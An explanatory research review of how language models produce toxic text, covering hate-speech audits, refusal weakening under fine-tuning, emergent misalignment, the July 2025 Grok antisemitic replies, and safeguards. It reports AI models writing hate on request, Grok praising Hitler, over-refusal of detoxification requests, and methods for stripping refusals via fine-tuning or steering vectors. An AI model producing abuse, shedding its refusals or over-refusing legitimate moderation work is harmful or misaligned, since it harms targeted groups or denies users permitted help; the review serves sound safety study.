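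Becker and colleagues do not break down the hateful responses by model. Based on their totals, anywhere from 29 to all 612 of Mistral's responses to plain prompts could have been hateful. Showing that Mistral writes hate on request most of the time therefore requires other evidence, such as *ToxiLab*'s success rate of at least 85% with example texts in the prompt.

### How much depends on the judge

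The two HateBench studies also show how uncertain the counts are. Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT together produced 49% more hateful responses in Becker and colleagues' study than in the original, 3,346 compared with 2,241. A change in the models cannot explain the increase, because all four are downloadable and both studies used the same versions.

The change of judge explains part of the difference. When Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini relabel the original responses, its errors would have raised the hateful count by 12%, from 3,641 to 4,090. In a check of 900 new responses, it wrongly labelled 59 as hateful and missed 19 that were. It made no errors on the 200 responses from gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-nano, so the zeros for those models are more trustworthy than the high counts for the older models.

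The two studies may also have differed in what they counted as a refusal. Shen and colleagues labelled 703 of OPT's responses as refusals, compared with 24 in the replication, although OPT is a base model that was not trained to refuse. They did not release the responses they labelled as refusals, so Becker and colleagues could not find the cause of the difference.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested the effect of the judge by having Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B label the same responses. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. On ToxiGen, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mainly about responses that mixed help with disclaimers or gave help indirectly.

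A human check did not resolve the judges' disagreement. Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them reviewed 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and sided with Llama in 47 and Qwen in 41. Those numbers cannot both be right, because a reviewer can agree with at most one of two conflicting labels. The cases supposedly came from XSTest, a benchmark on which their own reliability figures show no disagreement.

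Different definitions of compliance widen the gap between the studies' results. Kim and Kim told their judge to count any attempt to provide the requested information as compliance, even after a refusal or a warning. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only responses with toxic, harmful or discriminatory content. The table compares the four models that both studies tested.

| Model | OR-Bench (Al Hasan and Biswas) | AdvBench (Kim and Kim) | MaliciousInstruct (Kim and Kim) |
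|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.79% | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16% | 13% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00% | 3% | 4% |

The absolute compliance rates differ widely between studies. Qwen2.5-7B looks almost perfectly safe on OR-Bench but complied with a quarter of the requests in MaliciousInstruct. The prompts and judges differ, and the two studies may have used different versions of Mistral, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed. The order of the models is more consistent. Mistral complied most often on all three sets of prompts, and Gemma had the lowest rate or tied for it. These audits are therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than for predicting how often a given model will comply.

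### Few tests of the smallest models

The audits provide little evidence about models small enough to run on a phone or a basic laptop. Al Hasan and Biswas tested only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and the smallest model of known size in HateBench had 6.7 billion. Kim and Kim included models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, but they trained these from base versions themselves, so the results don't show how the developers' own instruction-tuned versions behave. Gemma-2B appears to be the only released instruction-tuned model under 3 billion parameters in these studies, and it was tested with questions about crime.

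Studies that include newer models have not filled the gap. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) involves rewriting, but the task was to detoxify hate speech, and the smallest of its nine models had 7 billion parameters.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). The ADL asked the models for arguments denying the Holocaust, instructions for making explosives, and the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. The Forward reports scores out of 100 for how well the models avoided providing harmful content. Among the open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 57. OpenAI's closed models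 GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 94 and 75.

Gemma-3's low score suggests that the caution of earlier Gemma models does not necessarily carry over to later ones. The scores combine hateful writing with practical help for an attack, so they do not show which Gemma-3 was more likely to provide.

None of the academic audits included Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model that failed to make polite replies toxic in the EdiText experiment. Results for the larger Qwen2.5-7B don't settle whether the smaller model was refusing. The 7B model's low harmful compliance on OR-Bench might suggest refusal, but its 25% on MaliciousInstruct suggests the opposite, and neither result comes from a rewriting task.

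## What training on a small set of texts does

A refusal rate describes a model as its developer released it. Someone can make that rate irrelevant by training a separate generator that never learned to refuse or by training the released model further. Experiments differ a good deal in how much text this takes and in whether the resulting model produces abuse or only complies more readily.

### A generator that learns from toxic posts

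*ToxiGAN* describes a generative adversarial network, in which a generator writes samples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained a small generator for each kind of toxic text in a dataset, such as racism or sexism, first by having it imitate real posts with that label. They also used Llama 3.2, a chat model with 1 billion parameters, but only to write neutral sentences modelled on the dataset's harmless posts, which did not trigger its refusal training.

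After the imitation stage, each generator's training alternated between two objectives. One round rewarded sentences whose meaning was far from that of the neutral ones, and the next rewarded output that the discriminator classified as a real post with the right label. The researchers kept the objectives separate because, in a combined score, distance could dominate and produce text unlike any real post, or realism could dominate and leave the text close to neutral.

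The toxicity has to come from the labelled posts, because a sentence can be far from neutral text without being toxic. The neutral sentences still seem to help. SentiGAN, an older system that doesn't use them, often wrote text that was less toxic than the real posts.

*ToxiGAN*'s output had Detoxify toxicity scores similar to or higher than those of the real data on all four datasets. If the averages for the real data included neutral posts, the largest group in every dataset, they would be easy to match. Some of the output is also barely coherent. One published sample strings together references to Muslims, death and terrorism without forming a sentence.

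The researchers also asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B for toxic samples, and found that aligned models tended to write fluent but neutral or "diluted" text. When they compared each method's closest match to one hateful post about Muslims, GPT-4o's was a call to let Muslim women participate freely in politics, while Mistral's was openly hateful. Training on diluted samples can make a detector worse. Adding GPT-4.1's samples to the training data lowered one detector's average F1 on hateful text from 0.440 to 0.427, while adding *ToxiGAN*'s raised it to 0.467. The researchers suspect that safety training causes the dilution, but they did not test this.

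In three of the four datasets, the generators learned from only about 2,000 toxic posts, because the researchers held back more than half of the data. Training took about 13 hours on one data-centre graphics card, and the trained system could write 16,000 samples in about a minute. It generates each sample from random numbers and a label, with no reference text, so it can produce new abuse in bulk but cannot make a particular message hostile.

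### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

Further training may change how often a model produces toxic text even when the training text isn't toxic. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) describes an early test of this. The researchers further trained six small instruction-tuned models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 2,400 prompts, many of them hostile, and counted the responses that a hate speech classifier labelled as toxic.

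| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' instruction tuning had made all four models with a public base version less toxic, and the extra training undid most or all of that reduction in three of them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations. The extra training may erase the effects of the models' safety training, in which case their toxicity rates should return to those of the base versions. Or the models may learn patterns from the new data, in which case different models should end up with similar rates. The results fit both explanations, since three models ended up with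 rates fairly close to or above those of their base versions, and all six ended up between 5.8% and 8.8%.

Most of the increase came from hostile prompts. Gemma-2-2B's rate of toxic output rose from 1.1% to 10% on prompts chosen for severe toxicity, but only from 0.2% to 1.4% on randomly chosen ones. The training made the model more likely to respond abusively to abusive prompts, which is very different from making a polite passage hostile.

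In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 harmless examples and looked at how they answered direct requests for insults, threats and other hate speech. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training. The average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's compliant answers to hate speech requests rose clearly, while Llama's average changed much less. Asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, the tuned Mistral gave a list that scored 0.899 on Perspective. The tuned Llama gave a vague remark about the economy that scored 0.040, but the automatic judge counted both answers as compliance.

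The new content seems to matter more than the training itself. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness rose far less. They describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the base versions, so it is unclear how much refusal training the models had to begin with.

### Refusal weakens, but harmful requests remain recognisable

A model that refuses less after harmless training might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and comply anyway. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 120 of these versions with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, using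 1,600 harmless examples for each. They made the other 18 by training all the parameters of two models.

Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 cases. The type of data made a large difference. Among the seven main models, two collections of general instructions raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, and a collection of programming instructions raised it by 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. LoRA training on the instruction collections raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Repeat runs with the same model and data differed by up to 26 points, so the result of one fine-tune doesn't reliably predict the result of the next.

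To see what the models still recognised, Cao and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each request a score based on a weighted sum of the model's activations. They fitted the probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, measuring how well it worked by:

separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) ÷ spread of the scores

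At the end of the user's request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, where models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that a model complied with had moved furthest. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, where harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly separable after harmless training while the tendency to comply increased.

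The models therefore still contained information about which requests were harmful. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe can find such information in the activations even if the model does not use it. Their probes also worked less well on requests from other sources, even in the original models.

These results mean that a released open-weight model's refusal to write toxic text is weak evidence that a fine-tuned version will also refuse, even if the fine-tuning had an innocent purpose. But the harmful requests covered many subjects besides abuse, and a more compliant model may still soften what it writes, as Fraser and colleagues' Llama did.

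### When narrow training spreads to abuse

Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in GPT-4o by training it on sets of 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They found a feature inside the model that became more active after this training and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

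The name suggests a direct link to toxic text, but their score counted malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A courteous plan to rob a bank would count, while a rude but harmless reply would not. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide better evidence by scoring abusive and toxic content separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them on prompts outside the subject of the training. Their measure is the share of the possible increase that occurred:

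shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model's abuse rate rose from 10% to 28%, for example, the shift would be 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 0.2.

| Model | Average shift in abusive and toxic content |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.162 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 |

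Narrow training can thus make a model more abusive, though the size of the effect varies widely and isn't clearly related to model size. Ministral's figure may be inflated because the training also damaged its general abilities. The two newest models barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of the model's unusual architecture, so its result of zero doesn't rule out an effect from other kinds of training.

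Training the models on the same prompts with good answers hardly raised misalignment. Most of these control sets were narrow, more like the maths and medical questions that usually left refusals intact than like general instructions, so this result need not contradict Cao and colleagues.

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that such quick recoveries can be an artefact of the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, their models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

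### A steering vector from a single example

The smallest training set in this literature has one example. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) paired a request for a simple web server with a piece of malicious code. Dunefsky then adjusted a steering vector, but not the model's parameters, until Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a programming model with 14 billion parameters, was much more likely to write that code. Four such vectors, each trained on a different piece of malicious code, made harmful answers to unrelated questions far more common.

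When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the unsteered model never used "surveil" or "suppress" in 100 answers. With the four vectors, "surveil" appeared in 2 to 27 answers out of 100, and "suppress" in 3 to 19. The vectors often triggered refusals, so Dunefsky combined them with another vector that made refusals less likely. That added vector had much less effect on its own.

One example may be enough because a single vector has little capacity to memorise it. A researcher from the original study of insecure code suggested this in a comment, noting that fine-tuning had needed varied data. Fine-tuning adjusts many parameters, so the model can memorise the training examples, whereas a vector has to draw on something more general that the model already represents.

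Even for misalignment, Dunefsky's vectors left many answers harmless, and stronger steering led the model back to code and hacking instead of making its answers more consistently malicious. The four vectors also pointed in fairly different directions (their median cosine similarity was 0.27, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so training on one example did not find a unique "misalignment" direction.

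The experiment is of limited relevance to toxicity because Dunefsky scored whether answers were harmful, not whether they were abusive, and did not give the model a passage to rewrite. The result shows that one example can change a model's behaviour well beyond that example, so a single toxic text could plausibly have a similar effect. No one has tested whether such a text would make the model openly abusive, or whether the model would keep the content of a reference text while being steered.

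### How much text each route needed

The table compares these experiments with some of the earlier ones.

| Route | Text used | Access assumed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-example steering vector | 1 example, plus a prompt for the refusal vector | Model's activations | Misaligned answers |
| Imitating a user's posts | 30 tweets in the prompt | Ordinary prompting | More toxic replies |
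| LM-Steer | 30 texts | Output embeddings | Less toxic text |
| DExperts | About 650 toxic comments and a similar non-toxic set | Scores of candidate words | Less toxic text |
| Harmless fine-tuning with LoRA | 1,600 examples | Permission to fine-tune | Weaker refusal in 66 of 120 runs |
| *ToxiGAN* | About 2,000 toxic posts | Own generator and a graphics card | New toxic text |
| Narrow fine-tuning of GPT-4o | 6,000 flawed examples | Permission to fine-tune | Misaligned answers |
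| EdiText | 12,953 sets of replies | Own editor and a graphics card | Toxic rewrites |

*ToxiLab*'s fine-tuning stage, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts, falls in the same range as the narrow fine-tuning.

The methods do different tasks, so the amounts of text they used are not directly comparable. EdiText is the only one that rewrote a given passage, and it needed the most text. The methods that used 30 texts or fewer all relied on a large model already trained on vast amounts of other writing, so their examples only had to point it towards something it could already do. EdiText and *ToxiGAN*'s generators had to learn much more from their own data.

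Access may be a bigger constraint than data. Anyone with suitable hardware can privately fine-tune or steer an open-weight model or a generator they have built themselves. Fine-tuning a closed model means using the developer's service, which the developer can monitor. When Fraser and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, each fine-tune cost only $17 to $38. Partway through the experiment, however, OpenAI flagged their account for producing political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten of the test questions.

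## A deployed case: Grok's hostile replies in July 2025

The operator of a closed chatbot can change its tone without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every message. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. xAI blamed a faulty update that restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

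X users call on Grok publicly by typing "@grok" in a post, so each exchange starts from a short text written by a user. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok answers in the same thread, often in under 450 characters.

### How the replies unfolded

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek reports that xAI changed Grok's published system prompt over that weekend, adding instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

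The update that xAI later blamed went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Around then, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in the Texas floods as "future fascists". CBS News reports that Grok identified someone in a screenshot as Steinberg and insinuated that the surname was typical of such people. When users asked what the reply meant, Grok generalised about Jewish surnames and left-wing activism. One user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Adolf Hitler.

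Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Grok No*, implies that a user had set this up by offering it a choice of names. Other replies contained violent depictions of sexual assault, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Sixteen members of the US Congress later wrote to xAI that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), does not give the total number of replies in that hour, so readers can't calculate what share were antisemitic.

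xAI disabled Grok's public replies at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, roughly 16 hours after the update. It also removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

### xAI's explanation and fix

xAI published an apology and an explanation on the night of 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the main findings, and a personal website, *Groks instructies*, reproduces nearly the whole statement. xAI maintained that the language model itself was not at fault. The update had caused the surrounding software to add 11 outdated instructions to Grok's input.

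To find the harmful ones, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one component and check whether the behaviour changes. These tests led xAI to blame three instructions:

- Grok should speak bluntly and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and "reflect that in your response".
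- It should reply like a human and be engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

xAI singled out the instruction about tone. It said this had led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, ahead of responding responsibly or refusing. The third instruction may have made matters worse, because a reply that matches a hostile post without repeating it has to add something hostile of its own.

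xAI deleted all 11 instructions and tested Grok again on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It also added monitoring and pre-release checks, and promised to publish the new system prompt.

### How the case resembles attribute editing

In attribute editing, the person running the system normally chooses the target attribute. When a model is instructed to reflect the tone of a post, the post's writer makes that choice, so the same instruction can call for a courteous or a hostile reply depending on the post. The post serves as an example text, much like the 30 tweets that made models' replies more toxic in the experiment on imitating social media users.

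A public thread can also amplify the effect. Once Grok has posted a hostile reply, that reply becomes part of the context for its next one. Mowshowitz suggests that the model then predicts what a writer of such text would write next, which can be worse. In its statement, xAI described a similar problem, in which Grok reinforced leanings that users had already triggered in a thread. This feedback doesn't occur when an editor rewrites a passage only once.

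The resemblance has limits. Grok is a large commercial model, so the incident is not evidence about small ones. It was writing replies, so it had no reference text to preserve. Nobody at xAI appears to have wanted this result, whereas a person who toxifies a message intends to make it toxic. Many users were trying to provoke Grok, although Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

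Text other than the post Grok was answering may also have influenced its replies. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), summarising a Rolling Stone report, says Grok apparently absorbed a large amount of antisemitic abuse that people had directed at the Steinberg account. CBS News reports that users noticed Grok seemed to draw on far-right troll accounts.

A later fault shows how text from outside a conversation can have this effect. Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, gave undesirable answers when asked for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

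### How convincing the explanation is

Grok's private chat provides some support for xAI's explanation. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the chat stayed available after xAI froze the public account, and Mowshowitz found no reports of similar behaviour in the private chat. If both versions used the same model, the cause probably lay in the public version's instructions or in the posts it was reading. But this doesn't single out the three instructions that xAI blamed, partly because a private chat also lacks a thread of other people's provocations.

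There is also independent evidence that short instructions can noticeably change Grok's answers. The New York Times used Grok's API to test system prompts from different dates on 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI's changes up to 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The test used single political questions, so it did not recreate the hostile threads.

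The timing is harder to reconcile with xAI's account. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes an exchange on 5 July, more than two days before the update, in which a user asked Grok whether "a particular group" was behind subversive themes in films. Grok accepted the premise, claimed that Jewish people dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios, and linked this to progressive influence on films. This reply was milder than those of 8 July, so the update may have worsened an existing tendency, but it cannot have created it.

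The "politically incorrect" line may also have contributed. It was in effect throughout the 16 hours, and xAI didn't mention it in its explanation. A user whom Mowshowitz quotes pointed to a larger change two days earlier, which had removed warnings about X posts and search results. That change could also have made Grok more susceptible to extremist posts.

xAI had restored a version of the "politically incorrect" line by 15 July, which suggests that the company did not consider it the main cause. Grok 4 was in use by then, so Grok's behaviour after that date says little about what the line had done to Grok 3.

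Some experts doubted that a system prompt alone could explain the replies. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. Mowshowitz was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Both commented before xAI disclosed the 11 outdated instructions, so their doubts do not apply directly to its later explanation.

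Messing's broader argument still applies. Developers would normally rely on training or a separate hate speech detector to prevent hateful output, not on the system prompt alone. If three sentences were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, its other protections must have been weak. The sentences therefore explain what triggered the replies better than they explain why Grok was so vulnerable.

xAI did not publish the threads it used in its ablations, the number of replies it generated or how often they were hostile with each instruction removed. An ablation also has a built-in limitation. It can show that the behaviour depended on an instruction when everything else was in place, but not that the instruction would have been enough by itself.

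Outsiders could have given the 11 instructions to Grok through its programming interface, but they could not repeat the tests because xAI had deleted many of the original posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI had also released no detailed documentation of how it controls the model. Screenshots are a poor substitute for the deleted posts because users chose the most shocking replies. Mowshowitz also warns that posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

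xAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The instruction about tone probably made Grok's replies much worse, but the earlier Hollywood reply shows that Grok could produce antisemitic text without it.

### What regulators have done

No regulator appears to have published a finding on the cause. Kolodny reports in *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts* that the European Commission called in xAI's representatives the following week. The members of Congress asked xAI whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism, and gave it until 11 August 2025 to reply.

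On 19 September 2025, the Commission sent X a formal request for information that included questions about the antisemitic replies, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. The release announced a new investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and its main example is sexualised images rather than antisemitism. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient access to data for researchers.

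The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a potential risk. This suggests a gap in X's oversight of the chatbot but does not help establish which instructions caused the July replies.

### Use in the wild and the problem of attribution

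Most public use of Grok is more ordinary. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites an analysis of 41,000 interactions in which people mainly looked for information, checked facts and debated. It also cites a study in which corrections involving Grok attracted fewer personal attacks than corrections made directly by people.

Some users ask Grok for mockery. *Asking Grok* (2026), which examined 169,137 prompt-reply pairs from March to May 2025, gives "Based on my posts, roast me" as an example of a request for humour. This request turns the user's own short texts into mild insults with their consent. A similar request about another person's posts, made without that person's consent, could produce harassment.

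In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok against real people by having it alter their photographs, and Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. This is strong evidence that people will misuse an easily accessible editing tool, but it does not show how often they do the same with text.

Grok's replies in July 2025 do not show whether anyone has used attribute editing in an organised campaign of abuse. Such a campaign would be difficult to recognise, because someone who runs an open-weight model privately can post its output under any name, and no developer has a record of the request. Grok's replies, by contrast, came from a labelled account in public threads, and Grok's operator could investigate them.

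It is hard to tell from a hostile message how it was produced. The message need not resemble the passage it came from, whereas an altered photograph may still show a recognisable person or background. EdiText's clearly toxic rewrites kept so little of the original wording that an investigator might not connect the two. Even a close match would not prove that a model was involved, because a person can replace a few polite phrases with insults by hand. If a model did write the message, the wording would rarely reveal whether its user had prompted it, steered it or trained an editor.

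Automatic detection is of limited help with single messages. Suppose a model wrote 100 of the 10,000 hostile messages on a platform. A classifier about as accurate as the one Pagan and colleagues used might catch 85% of the machine-written messages and wrongly flag 15% of the human ones. It would then flag 85 machine-written messages and 1,485 human ones, so only about 5% of the flagged messages would be machine-written.

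An investigator with hundreds of messages from one account could look for repeated insults and other patterns. Those patterns would be harder to find if the messages were spread across many accounts, and harder still if other people joined in with their own abuse.

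## Safeguards and how well they hold

It is rarely clear from a hostile message how the sender produced it, so most safeguards either change the model beforehand or screen text regardless of its origin. The effects of training last until someone alters the model, and a filter works only on text that passes through it. Few safeguards cover more than one or two of the ways of producing toxic text.

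### Refusal training and its cost to detoxification

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for declining. This is meant to block the simplest route, asking a chat model to write abuse, but it works well in some model families and badly in others. In the HateBench replication, gpt-oss-20b wrote nothing hateful, while Mistral-7B-Instruct hardly ever refused.

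Refusal training affects only the model that receives it. EdiText and ToxiGAN's generators were never trained to refuse, and further training often weakens a chat model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. So refusal training mostly stops people who have only a chat model and give up when it refuses. They may be most of the people who would try, since training an editor takes far more effort than typing a request.

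The main drawback of safeguards is that they also block some requests to remove toxicity. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* tested nine models on about 47,000 toxic English texts from three collections, asking for a detoxified version of each text with the same meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one collection to 32.5% for Mixtral 8×7B on another. An automatic judge also counted a rewrite as a refusal if it added moral advice, so the rates of outright refusal were probably lower.

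The choice of texts mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Mixtral had the lowest rate of all nine models on ParaDetox, at 3.7%, and the highest on HateXplain, at 32.5%. The researchers think this is likely to be because HateXplain names many more identity groups. To see which subjects set off refusals, they calculated a ratio for each:

bias ratio = subject's share of refused texts ÷ subject's share of all texts

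A ratio of 1 means that models refused texts on that subject about as often as any others. The average was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. If a model refused 10% of all texts, a ratio of 1.63 would mean it refused about 16% of those about nationality. Texts about gender and sex had a ratio of 0.81.

The ratio does not separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of the hostility around the name. Models also tended to refuse the more toxic texts, and the posts about nationality may have been more toxic. But Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates differ between groups even on harmless prompts, so the names themselves probably have some effect.

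The researchers consider swearing less important, because only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained swear words. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the whole collection contained them. If that share was also 20%, swearing made no difference, but if it was only 5%, swearing made a large difference.

Safety training may explain why models are so sensitive to wording. Kim and Kim, whose experiments tied stock refusals to particular words, describe a request as carrying two signals, its meaning and its vocabulary. Harmful requests in safety training data tend to contain alarming words, so a model can learn to react to the words alone.

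Llama-3.1-8B answered more harmless but risky-sounding questions when the stock refusal came at the end of the training answers instead of the beginning. The share it answered rose from about 40% to 60% on one test set and to 54% on another, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 4% or less.

The best results came from training answers that dropped the stock refusal and explained what was wrong with the particular request, for example by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal rather than that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. Llama then answered 80% and 72% of the harmless questions, and complied with 4% and 5% of the harmful ones. The change only requires rewriting a few hundred training answers. Kim and Kim did not test it on detoxification, where the prompt always contains something offensive, so the benefit there could be smaller.

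Refusals that depend on wording also block the wrong people. A moderator who wants to clean up a racist post has to include its insults and the name of the group in the prompt. When someone wants to make a courteous message hostile, the text they paste in is harmless and only the instruction reveals their purpose. No one appears to have counted refusals in both directions on the same pairs of texts, which would show how serious this imbalance is.

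### Classifiers that check the output

A classifier that checks finished text can catch the output of a chatbot, a steered model or a privately run editing model, provided that someone runs it before the text reaches its target. In practice, either the chatbot's operator or the platform where the message appears has to do this. The classifier offers no protection in a private email or on a site that doesn't moderate.

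Becker and colleagues tested nine detectors on the 7,838 machine-written texts in the original HateBench collection, which people had labelled as hateful or not hateful. TweetHate, an open detector, had the highest F1 score, at 0.844. OpenAI's older and newer moderation models both scored 0.838, Perspective scored 0.819, and the two versions of Detoxify scored 0.802 and 0.811.

OpenAI's newer model caught 85% of the hateful texts, and 82% of the texts it flagged were hateful. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless texts. All the texts came from prompts about identity groups, which are hard for detectors, so its false alarm rate should be lower on ordinary conversation.

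Accuracy varied widely depending on which model wrote the text. Some of this variation comes from F1 itself, which tends to be higher when more of the texts are hateful. The last column of the table gives the F1 a detector would get by flagging every text.

| Model that wrote the texts | Share that were hateful | F1 of OpenAI's newer detector | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.941 | 0.836 |
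| Vicuna-7B | 62% | 0.928 | 0.762 |
| Dolly2-7B | 36% | 0.801 | 0.533 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 45% | 0.675 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.658 | 0.469 |
| OPT-6.7B | 27% | 0.614 | 0.430 |

There is only weak evidence for Becker and colleagues' conclusion that detectors are much worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote relatively little hateful text, which by itself lowers the F1 score, and the detector did even worse on OPT, an older base model. The result for Baichuan2 is more worrying, because the detector did only slightly better than flagging everything would have. The eight detectors with results on a collection of human-written posts all scored lower on those posts than on the machine-written texts overall.

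OpenAI's newer moderation model was no more accurate than the older one on this collection. When Becker and colleagues altered hateful texts to avoid detection, the newer model's miss rate was about 5 percentage points lower, but it still missed most of them. It also came first on the newly generated texts, but GPT-5-mini had supplied most of the labels. Becker and colleagues suspect that the moderation model did well there partly because OpenAI made both it and GPT-5-mini.

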